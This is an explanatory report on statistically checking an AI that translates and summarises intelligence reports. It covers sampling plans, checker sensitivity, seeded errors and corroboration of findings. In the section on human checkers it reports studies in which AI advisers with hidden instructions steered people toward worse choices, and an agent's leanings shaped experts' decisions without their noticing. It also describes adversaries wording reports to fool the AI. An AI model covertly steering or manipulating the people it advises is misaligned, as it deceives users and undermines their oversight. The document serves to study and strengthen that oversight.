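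Deterrence does apply to the people around the model. For example, a contractor might be tempted to quietly substitute a cheaper model. This would probably cause many errors, which a sample of 300 would be quite likely to expose.

### Accepting or rejecting a day's work

An agency may only need to decide whether to use the day's output, rather than know its precise error rate. Industrial inspectors developed acceptance sampling for decisions like this. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. Some bullets had to be tested to reduce the risk of failures in battle, but testing all of them would have left none to ship.

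The inspector draws n items from a batch and rejects the batch if more than c of them are defective. As NIST explains in *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, the inspector may reject a good batch, which hurts the producer, or accept a bad one, which hurts the customer. Before choosing n and c, the producer and customer agree on what counts as a good batch and what counts as a bad one, usually leaving a gap between the two.

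Suppose the agency considers a day good if 0.5 percent of the AI's readings are wrong, and bad if 2 percent are. If it samples 300 readings and the checkers catch every error, the risks are as follows.

| Errors allowed in the sample | Chance of rejecting a good day | Chance of accepting a bad day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 78% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 44% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 15% |

A rule that allows no errors in the sample would reject most of the good days. If each rejection means holding back 200 findings while linguists reread the reports behind them, analysts would soon stop taking rejections seriously. Allowing three errors makes false alarms rare but lets through about one bad day in seven, and only a larger sample reduces both risks at once.

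Rejecting a batch also achieves little when all the batches are much the same. *Statistical Quality Control* gives the example of a factory whose products are on average 4 percent defective. Inspectors test 5 items from each batch of 50 and reject the batch if any of the 5 is defective. They reject 18.5 percent of the batches, but the ones they accept are still 3.6 percent defective, because the batches differ only by chance. Likewise, if an AI has the same error rate every day, a day with a bad sample is no worse than the others. The agency should look for the cause of the errors instead of discarding that day's work.

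Inspectors can save effort by drawing a small sample first and a second one if the result is unclear, but the original plan has to include the rule for doing so. A manager who keeps checking reports and stops whenever the result looks bad enough will eventually get a bad result by chance, even from a good AI. The OCC forbids examiners to change their chosen error rate or confidence level once they have selected the items. It also bars examiners who stop early from using the result to estimate a rate.

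*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that lets people stop checking whenever they like. It works like a series of bets. In a simple version for the agency, the linguists start with a stake of 1 and bet that the error rate is 3 percent rather than 1 percent. Every error multiplies the stake by 3 (0.03 divided by 0.01), and every clean report multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.97 divided by 0.99). If the true rate is 1 percent or less, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however often anyone looks. Three errors in the first 15 reports would bring the stake to about 21, and the linguists could stop and raise the alarm.

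### Errors concentrated in one dialect

Suppose 400 of the day's reports are in one dialect, and the AI mistranslates 40 percent of them but makes no mistakes elsewhere. That is 160 errors, or 0.8 percent of all reports. A random sample of 300 would have about a 9 percent chance of containing none of them. If it contained none, the agency would conclude, correctly, that the overall error rate is probably below 1 percent, but an analyst who depends on reports in that dialect would be getting bad translations 40 percent of the time.

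The overall limit still holds in this case because every report had the same chance of selection, but it doesn't apply to the dialect alone. The sample would contain about six reports in that dialect, and even if all six were sound, the dialect's error rate could be as high as 39 percent. To set a limit for one dialect, the agency needs a separate sample from it. For a limit of 5 percent, 59 reports would be enough if all of them were sound.

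In an OCC example, examiners check a sample of 31 loans from three channels and find two faulty ones, both among the five from the smallest channel. They may calculate a limit for all the loans together but not for that channel. If they are worried about it, they can draw a new sample from it alone.

Reviewers can also look for weak spots by checking the dialects and topics that seem most likely to cause trouble. Zhou and colleagues designed their betting method mainly for such searches, and sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. They warn that passing a targeted test does not certify an AI as reliable everywhere, unless the search was strong enough to find any weak group that existed. A targeted search also cannot provide an average error rate.

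The formulas fail if the agency draws reports in bunches. A linguist may find it quicker to read 20 reports from one source than 20 from different sources, since the names and background stay the same. But if the AI misreads one report from a source, it may well misread the next for the same reason, so 20 reports from one source provide less information than 20 independent ones.

*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

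D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of items sampled from each group, and ρ measures how alike the items in a group are, from 0 (no more alike than expected by chance) to 1 (identical). For a survey of brucellosis, a cattle disease that spreads within herds, the review uses 20 animals from each herd and a ρ of 0.09. D is then 2.71, which raises the required sample from 545 cattle to 1,477.

If the agency took 20 reports from each of 15 sources, and ρ were 0.2, D would be 4.8. The 300 reports would be worth about 63 independent ones, and finding no errors in them would be consistent with an error rate as high as roughly 5 percent, instead of 1 percent. The value of 0.2 is a guess, and an agency would have to measure ρ from its own past checks.

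### When the AI or the reports change

A sample describes only the period it came from, which matters when the agency pools several days to get a tighter limit on the error rate. If it checks 300 reports a day for ten days and finds no errors, the pooled sample is 3,000 reports, and the rule of three gives a limit of 0.1 percent. That still allows 200 errors among the 200,000 reports from those ten days. If an update on the last morning made the AI worse, all 200 could have occurred that day, for an error rate of 1 percent. The agency has therefore learned no more about the newest version than it would from the last day's sample alone.

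Commercial AI services have changed in this way without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests to the wrong type of server, at first affecting 0.8 percent of requests to one model. A routine change on August 29 to how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. Users whose requests went to the wrong server were likely to be sent there again, so some of them had far more trouble than the average suggests.

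Anthropic already used spot checks, benchmarks and limited trial releases, but these did not catch the problems in time. This was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because privacy controls restricted which conversations engineers could look at. Security compartments could cause similar trouble in an intelligence agency if the people who check the AI are not allowed to see the most sensitive reports. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

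Tracking the model version isn't enough to spot such changes. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, summarises a later episode in which users of Anthropic's coding tool complained for two months about declining quality. The faults were in the software around the models, not the models themselves. One caused the tool to keep deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so that it seemed forgetful. An agency should therefore treat any change to the surrounding software as a possible change in the error rate, and start a new count.

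The reports can also change, even if the AI does not. When fighting breaks out in a new region, many reports may suddenly contain unfamiliar place names and a dialect that was rare the week before. A limit based on last month's samples applies to last month's mix of reports and may not hold for the new one.

Spreading a random sample evenly over time is sensible, but it can leave too few items from each period to estimate that period's error rate precisely. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of AI benchmarks, used a model to screen papers and then checked random samples of those it rejected. The sample from the largest pool of rejected papers included 40 from each year, spread over the months. The survey concluded that the samples were too small for precise error estimates for single years and called the result "not proof of negligible omissions". An agency that checks reports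 discarded by its AI would need similar caution about error estimates for any particular week.

### An adversary who needs only a few reports

The discussion so far has assumed that errors are accidental. A foreign intelligence service that knows about the AI could word three reports so that the AI misreads them or rates them as routine. A daily sample of 300 would have only about a 4 percent chance of including at least one of them. Drawing the sample at random is still useful because it prevents the adversary from predicting which reports the agency will check, but with only three reports, the adversary would probably escape the sample anyway.

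The error rate is also a poor guide to the damage. If the AI misreads three reports in 20,000, its error rate is only 0.015 percent, but those three might be the only ones that mention an invasion. A long run of clean samples gives no reassurance either, because it is evidence of how the AI handles ordinary reports, not reports designed to fool it. The agency could sample the most sensitive subjects more heavily, though an adversary may guess which ones those are.

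### Is sampling useless for rare disasters?

A single day's random sample will largely miss the errors that matter most to an intelligence agency. AI researchers face the same limit. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour too unlikely to appear in testing will still occur regularly once enough people use a model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers failures with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where simple sampling would take far too much computation. Even if 1 report in 100,000 contained such a failure, linguists who checked 300 reports a day would need about 1,000 days for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

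Researchers have found ways around this for some failures. One is to break a rare event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-million event could be the end of six steps that each have a 1 in 10 probability, and each step takes far fewer trials to estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the model write many answers at once. They periodically shift effort towards the unfinished answers that seem, from signals inside the model, most likely to end in the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead repeats each test question many times to measure how often it produces the failure, then uses the riskiest questions to predict what will happen with many more questions.

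An agency could use such methods to test its AI before deployment, for instance to estimate how often it gives a forbidden kind of answer. They are less suitable for finding missed facts in foreign-language reports, because researchers have to specify the failure in advance and recognise it automatically across a great many answers. Only a linguist would notice that a summary has left out the harbour pilots' cancelled leave.

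The better reply to the sceptic is that daily samples put an upper bound on the rate of common errors, which may do more damage in total than the rare disasters. Without a sample, the agency could not tell whether the AI misreads 20 reports a day or 2,000.

Samples can also reveal drift, meaning a gradual or sudden change in the error rate. Suppose the AI usually misreads 1 percent of reports, so a daily sample of 300 contains three errors on average. If the agency investigates whenever it finds eight or more, chance alone would trigger an investigation on about 1 percent of days. If an update raised the error rate to 4 percent, the probability of an investigation on the first day would be about 91 percent. A rise to 2 percent would be harder to detect, with about a 1 in 4 chance of an investigation each day, so it would take four days on average.

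Drift is easier to measure than the error rate, because the agency doesn't need to know how many errors its linguists miss. If they always notice 60 percent, the number they find quadruples when the true rate does. The comparison fails only if the share they notice changes too, for example because the linguists are tired or new to the job.

A rise in common errors may also be an early sign of critical ones when both have the same cause, such as a fault that cuts off the end of long reports. But the agency shouldn't assume that the two always rise and fall together. An update could improve the AI's everyday translation but make it worse with rare military terms, so the daily error count would fall while critical errors increased.

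## How well do people catch AI errors?

A person who checks an AI's work may notice 80% of the errors or less than a third of them, depending largely on the kind of error. An agency needs to know this share, called the checker sensitivity, because a clean sample is less reassuring when checkers miss more errors.

### Errors that a checker can look up

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 paid online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the workers had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same task.

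| Error in the figure | How often the workers caught it |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The workers missed more than two thirds of the errors that depended on the rules, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. They also rejected correct figures. To see why one figure was correct, workers had to understand two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent accepted it.

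In the port report, a wrong sailing date would be like a wrong digit, and crediting the clerk with what the cousin saw would be like taking a figure from the wrong cell. Deciding whether the pilots' cancelled leave belongs in the summary is more like applying the rules. Linguists know their material far better than online workers know emissions accounting, but they also have to find omissions, and the experiment did not include any.

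Beck and colleagues varied the conditions at random. Some workers had to correct any figure they rejected, and they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. A spot-check form that requires a paragraph of explanation for each error could have the same effect. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no real difference, though it was only £0.75. Attitudes mattered more. Workers who had said in a survey a week earlier that they distrusted AI caught more of the errors but also raised some extra false alarms.

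### Cadets, experts and bad advice

Few experiments have tested people who do national security work. The closest recent one, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

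In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for factors such as age and knowledge of AI. These rates show fairly modest automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

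The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested. The "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, so the cadets were responding to a label, although Kahn and colleagues see the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust. An agency that tells its linguists that a model has passed rigorous trials may make them less watchful.

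Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but they counted any failure to switch as a rejection, and the total seems to include people who already had the right answer. The study could not measure what happens when an AI fails to raise an alarm, which is the situation a linguist faces when the AI has rated a report as routine.

Wrong advice did more damage in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers chose difficult questions that the AI would get wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. With AI available, hardly anyone declined. Participants with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, yet nearly twice as confident. The effect appeared even when the AI's answer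 was shown without anyone asking for it. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes helped, but participants still declined far less often than people without AI. A linguist who can't make sense of a passage should be able to record "cannot tell", but may be less willing to do so with a fluent AI translation alongside.

People are also poor judges of whether an AI has helped them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points, and at least three quarters of participants still called them helpful. Linguists' satisfaction with a translation tool is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy.

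Expertise seems to help when people are doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four studies without such evidence, experts worked on tasks that fitted their profession, while many of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the result. In Iqbal's small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and so completed less.

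But experience doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. The Transmitter cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. It also describes an experiment in which manipulated asking prices for houses swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted the influence, but the agents mostly denied it.

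### Judgment calls

Many of a checker's decisions, such as whether an omitted detail was important, have no clear right answer. In October 2026 Anthropic published a randomised trial of such decisions, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*. According to the paper, people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, which uses statistics to work out what causes what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it.

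Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical decisions along the way:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or their changes over time
- assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- give each farm equal weight or weight farms by production

Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. The agent was instructed to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option.

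The participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A fifth coin flip set the agent's leaning on the final recommendation. This leaning had a smaller direct effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

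When the participants later justified their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Most could accurately recall what they had decided, and just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that on 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. On 39 percent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Already having an opinion protected participants only partly, since those who had taken a side still switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed.

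The trial has important limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) points out that the stakes were low and the subject fairly neutral, and suspects that people are harder to sway on work they care about.

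Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The trial cannot show whether each participant was persuaded by a good argument or simply went along. The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in methods or code in 55 percent of analyses done without AI and 6 percent of those done with it.

For spot-checks, the main lesson is about judging relevance. If a linguist sees that the AI has rated the port report as routine shipping news, they may well agree, and give reasons that sound like their own. A manager reading those reasons could not tell whether the linguist had judged the report independently. The problem may be milder than in the trial, because there is no back-and-forth with a summary and the linguist's job is to find fault with it. But the AI probably leans the same way each time. When the researchers gave the agent no side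 to argue, it chose the same set of five options in 91 percent of runs. Ten linguists who defer to one model could therefore all agree because of the same leaning.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

As an AI improves, its checkers see fewer errors, and this alone may make them miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of other objects. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed about 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 picture in 100 did, they missed about 30 percent.

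The effect can be worse for a particular kind of target that almost never appears. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden objects in luggage, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest objects. Radiologists look for similarly rare targets. About 0.5 percent of screening mammograms show cancer, and one specific warning sign appears in fewer than 0.05 percent.

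People miss rare errors partly because, when they seldom find anything, they become quicker to decide that nothing is there. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that many misses disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer, because they had noticed the target but responded too quickly. Linguists should likewise be able to reopen a report they have just passed, which is easy to arrange but won't help with errors they never noticed.

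Feedback also affects whether people miss more when targets are rare. In a recent pair of experiments, about 100 people searched for a letter T among Ls and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They missed a larger share of the Ts when Ts were rare. Another group of about 100 got no feedback, and rarity made no reliable difference to the share they missed.

These are all visual tasks, and comparing a translation with its original is slower and more deliberate. Still, Kahn and colleagues cite a review with a similar finding for automation in general. People made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

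If the effect does carry over, it would lead an agency to overestimate how much its AI has improved. Suppose an update cuts the AI's error rate from 4 percent to 1 percent, and the linguists, because errors are now rarer, catch only 60 percent of them instead of 80 percent. The error rate they report would fall from 3.2 percent to 0.6 percent, a more than fivefold drop, when the true rate fell fourfold.

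### Planting errors in the queue

Airports can measure what their screeners miss by using threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, a message says it was artificial. If the screener lets the bag through, the software records a miss and notifies them. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see threats much more often than they would in real passengers' bags alone.

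An agency could do the same by planting errors in the checking queue. A senior linguist would take reports that the AI had handled correctly and alter the AI's version, for instance by deleting the sentence about the pilots' leave or changing "would probably sail" to "will sail". The altered items would go into the queue looking like any others. Linguists should know that the agency plants errors, but not which items contain them.

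Suppose the linguists check 300 sampled reports a day and the agency adds 15 seeded ones, which take another 75 minutes to read. If the AI's real error rate is 1 percent, the linguists would encounter about 18 errors in 315 reports instead of 3 in 300. After 20 working days, the results might look like this.

| Seeded error | Planted | Caught | Plausible range for the sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
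| Fabrication | 100 | 82 | 73–88% |
| Distortion | 100 | 70 | 60–78% |
| Omission | 100 | 40 | 31–50% |

Sensitivity is worth measuring separately for fabrications and omissions. If the linguists found eight real fabrications and eight real omissions in the same month, dividing each count by the sensitivity for that type of error would give about 10 fabrications and 20 omissions in the reports they read. The raw counts alone would make the two problems seem equally common.

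Seeding may also make checkers more alert. In experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, and most failed. Short bursts of retraining with many targets and full feedback worked, and people stayed alert when they went back to searching for rare targets without feedback. A linguist could similarly start each shift with a short batch containing many seeded errors and get immediate feedback.

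Seeded errors have to resemble real ones, and an unrelated attention test is a poor substitute. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, some participants had to respond to an occasional red circle as well as the events they were watching for. This narrowed the gap in detection between rare and common events, but only because participants missed more of the common ones.

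Planted errors will never perfectly resemble real ones. An agency can only plant the kinds of error it already knows about, and the Airport Scanner results suggest that practice at spotting common kinds may do little to help people spot very rare ones. Real errors that linguists missed at first and someone found later are better to plant than invented ones. The system also has to remove every planted item before the results leave it, because an invented missile shipment that reached an analyst would be worse than most of the AI's own mistakes.

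### How consistently people grade analysis

American intelligence agencies already have people check finished products against written standards. The 2004 law behind ICD 203 requires regular, detailed reviews of finished products on chosen topics. ODNI's evaluators use a rating scale based on the directive, which contains nine tradecraft rules. National Intelligence University (2024) says these rules are known by one-word names such as "sourcing" and "uncertainty". The blog post *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* (2019) noted that the document describing the scale did not appear to be public.

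*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, identifies three assumptions behind the system: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. Their experiments cast doubt on the first. When assessors used a rubric based on ICD 203, their individual ratings were not reliable, but the combined ratings of three or more assessors were. In one of the group's tests, 15 people independently graded 64 reports about hypothetical intelligence problems.

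Several raters do better because each brings some private quirks, such as strictness about sourcing or a headache that day, and these partly cancel out in an average. If r is the reliability of one rater, from 0 to 1, the average of k independent raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of five has a reliability of 0.77. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. If all three raters read the same AI-written assessment first, they may share its mistakes, and averaging will only make those mistakes look more trustworthy.

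Grading finished products also cannot replace spot-checks, because a well-argued product could score highly even if it relied on an AI summary that left out the pilots' leave. ODNI asks agencies to identify critical gaps in their information, but an analyst can hardly report a gap hidden by the AI's omission.

### Which precautions work?

The evidence favours having linguists read the original before they see the AI's version, although none of these experiments compared the two orders directly. The cadets, who judged first, seldom switched to a wrong answer, while in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments the mere presence of an AI answer affected people's judgment. But many of the practitioners in Anthropic's trial abandoned opinions they already had. The checking software should therefore lock the linguist's notes before it displays the AI's version. The linguist can still revise their verdict,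 and the agency can track how much the AI sways them by counting how often they do so and in which direction.

**Blind double-checking.** If two linguists each notice 60 percent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they will notice 84 percent. Their false alarms also add up. But they would find more errors in total if each read 300 different reports than if both read the same 300. A second reading is most valuable for measuring sensitivity without planting errors.

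Suppose the first linguist finds 12 real errors in a batch, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The first caught 6 of the second's 10 errors, which suggests a sensitivity of 60 percent. The estimated total is then 12 / 0.6 = 20 errors. The two found 16 between them, so about four probably escaped both. Ecologists use the same calculation to count fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if some errors are so subtle that everyone misses them, and seeded errors can help reveal this. The method also fails if both linguists saw the AI's version first, because they may overlook the same things.

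There is much less evidence for rotating checkers between jobs. Rotation should at least keep a linguist who trusts the AI too much from being the only one to check a particular source for months. But a newcomer may not know that a port's pilots rarely have their leave cancelled, and the workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment did worst on errors that required understanding to catch. Swapping linguists who cover the same country would avoid most of that loss of knowledge.

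**Time limits.** Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time and accuracy. After adjusting for other factors, they found that slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Earlier research they cite found that a first suggestion influences people more when they have less time to decide. It is therefore safer to limit how many reports a linguist checks in a day than to limit the minutes spent on each one. Hurried approval of targets in war is the extreme case, but a linguist with 40 reports left at the end of a shift has a similar reason to agree with the AI.

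## When does another source confirm an AI finding?

A linguist who catches every translation error still cannot tell whether the original report was true. An analyst needs another source to check that. The value of that source depends on how likely it would be to agree if the finding were false, and on whether both sources got their information from the same place.

### Weighing one report

Suppose the AI reports that a foreign government has moved a missile workshop to a new site. Beforehand, the analyst thought there was a 10 percent chance of such a move. For simplicity, this example treats the AI and the reports behind it as one source. That source reports a move 90 percent of the time when the workshop has moved and 10 percent of the time when it hasn't.

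In 100 such cases, the workshop would move in 10, and the source would report nine of those moves. The source would also wrongly report a move in nine of the other 90 cases. Half of its 18 reports would therefore be right, so a report raises the chance of a move from 10 percent to 50 percent.

Odds give the same answer more quickly. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting a report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Here it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the rule for updating is:

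new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 9 gives even odds, or 50 percent. A second, independent source with the same record multiplies the odds by 9 again, which gives 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

The result depends heavily on how likely the analyst thought the move was before seeing either report. If the analyst had given it only a 1 percent chance, the same two reports would raise that to just 45 percent. A very surprising finding can therefore be more likely false than true even when an independent second source supports it.

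A low false alarm rate also matters more than a high detection rate. A source that reports only 20 percent of real moves, but wrongly reports a move 1 percent of the time when there is none, has a likelihood ratio of 20. Its agreement would raise the chance that a move happened from 50 to 95 percent. A source that reports every real move, but wrongly reports a move half the time when there is none, would raise it only to 67 percent.

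### A second source that repeats the first

The second multiplication by 9 is valid only if the sources are independent. In circular reporting, one claim reaches the analyst by several routes and looks like several sources. A source that repeats the first will report the move whether or not it happened, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that the move happened stays at 50 percent.

The analyst often doesn't know whether the sources share an origin. Suppose the second source has an even chance of just repeating the first, which has already reported a move. If the move is real, the second source reports it with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If there was no move, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, so the chance of a move rises only from 50 to about 63 percent.

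| Chance that the second source repeats the first | Chance of a move after both reports |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 25% | 74% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 50% |

AI creates some new ways for sources to share errors. For example, two honest informants who have never met may both write that a workshop is under repair. The AI may then misread the same dialect word in both reports as "relocated". The informants are independent, but the same AI translated both reports. When the AI describes a finding as "supported by 14 reports", it may have misread all 14 in the same way. A second AI model may make the same mistake.

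A finding can also come back to the agency that produced it. If the agency shares the finding with a partner service and the partner mentions it in a report, the AI may later read that report and treat it as independent support.

### Checking a finding step by step

The analyst should first restate the AI's finding as a claim that evidence could refute. If the AI reports "possible relocation of sensitive missile work", which almost nothing could contradict, the analyst might restate it as "the workshop moved its machine tools from the river plant to the hill site between 1 and 15 March". This may show that the reports support only part of the finding. For example, someone may have seen the tools leave, but nobody saw them arrive.

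Next, the analyst lists every input behind the finding and traces each one to its origin. Suppose the AI relied on an informant's report, a newspaper article, a partner service's summary and an intercepted phone call. The informant heard about the move from a truck driver, the newspaper quoted the same driver, and the partner service summarised the newspaper. The four inputs have only two origins, the driver and the call. The analyst also has to exclude all four when looking for corroboration, because the AI has already used them. They are easy to include by mistake, since a search of the agency's files for the hill site will probably return them first.

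The analyst then looks for a source from another collection discipline, such as imagery if the finding came from human sources. A satellite photograph doesn't depend on the driver's honesty or on how well the AI handles the dialect, but it can still mislead if an adversary has staged the scene. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy equipment to support one false story about where they would invade, so German analysts could have found agreement across several disciplines.

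The wording of the request can also bias the answer. An imagery specialist who is asked "Can you confirm that the workshop moved?" knows what to look for and may read too much into a blurred shape. "What changed at the river plant in March?" is a better question.

Before seeing the photograph, the analyst should write down what it would probably show if the finding were false. Trucks in the yard would be weak support if the plant receives deliveries most days. They might appear in 95 percent of photographs during a move and 80 percent at other times, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so seeing them would raise the chance of a move only from 50 to 54 percent. Cranes lifting machine tools onto trailers might appear in 60 percent of photographs during a move and only 5 percent at other times, so seeing them would raise the chance from 50 to 92 percent.

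Finally, the analyst records every attempt at corroboration, including those that failed. Suppose the finding is false and the analyst consults ten independent sources, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly reporting a move. The chance that at least one of them agrees with the finding is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If the analyst cites only that one, readers will think the finding has much better support than it does. In the example, if one source reports the move and an equally good source looked and found nothing, the finding is as likely to be true as it was before the analyst consulted either.

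### The Admiralty grades

Military intelligence services have a standard way to grade reports, the Admiralty system, which gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. It is usually credited to John Godfrey, who directed British naval intelligence early in the Second World War.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
| --- | --- |
| A: Reliable | 1: Confirmed |
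| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Cannot be judged | 6: Cannot be judged |

The two ratings are separate because a good source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can sometimes tell the truth. In the version that *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) sets out, information gets a 1, the top rating, only if other independent sources confirm it, however impressive the original report is.

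A source's letter rating depends on its past performance. According to the guidance reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), a source with no previous reporting must get an F. An F means that nobody has a basis for judging the source, not that the source is untrustworthy. A newly deployed AI would therefore start at F, however well it did in the developer's tests, and arguably return to F after any major update.

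An AI finding needs two reliability letters, one for the original source and one for the model. If a model with no track record summarises a report from a usually reliable informant, the informant should get a B and the model an F. With a single letter, analysts couldn't see which of the two was less reliable. The agency could record both, and give the model a separate letter for each language or task, since a good record with newspaper articles is little evidence of how well it handles intercepted calls.

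In practice, people struggle to keep the two scales apart. When researchers tested this, only about a quarter of participants treated the ratings as independent, and most assumed that a reliable source meant accurate information. Participants also disagreed widely about the probability each level stood for. Another weakness for checking AI findings is that readers can't tell from a 1 how anyone established that the sources were independent. A finding "confirmed" by the newspaper that quoted the truck driver could carry the same grade as one confirmed by a satellite.

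### Curveball

The best-known failure of corroboration in recent American intelligence concerns an Iraqi codenamed Curveball. In *The Record on Curveball*, a collection of declassified documents and commentary, Prados (2007) describes how he arrived in Germany in 1999, asked for asylum and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans shared his account with the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which passed it to the CIA. He spoke in English and Arabic, and his words were translated into German and then back into English. The CIA could not question him before the Iraq War.

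The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. A national estimate in October 2002 said Iraq had mobile plants and attributed this to multiple sources. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that the eyewitness account "has been corroborated by other sources".

Three other human sources gave one report each. The DIA issued a notice in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw that source's report, and analysts began using the report again two months later. Nobody told Powell about the notice. Another source took back the story in October 2003, after the invasion, and the details of the third remain largely secret. Several foreign intelligence services had also judged Curveball's core account reliable, but at least one of them was relying on his reporting.

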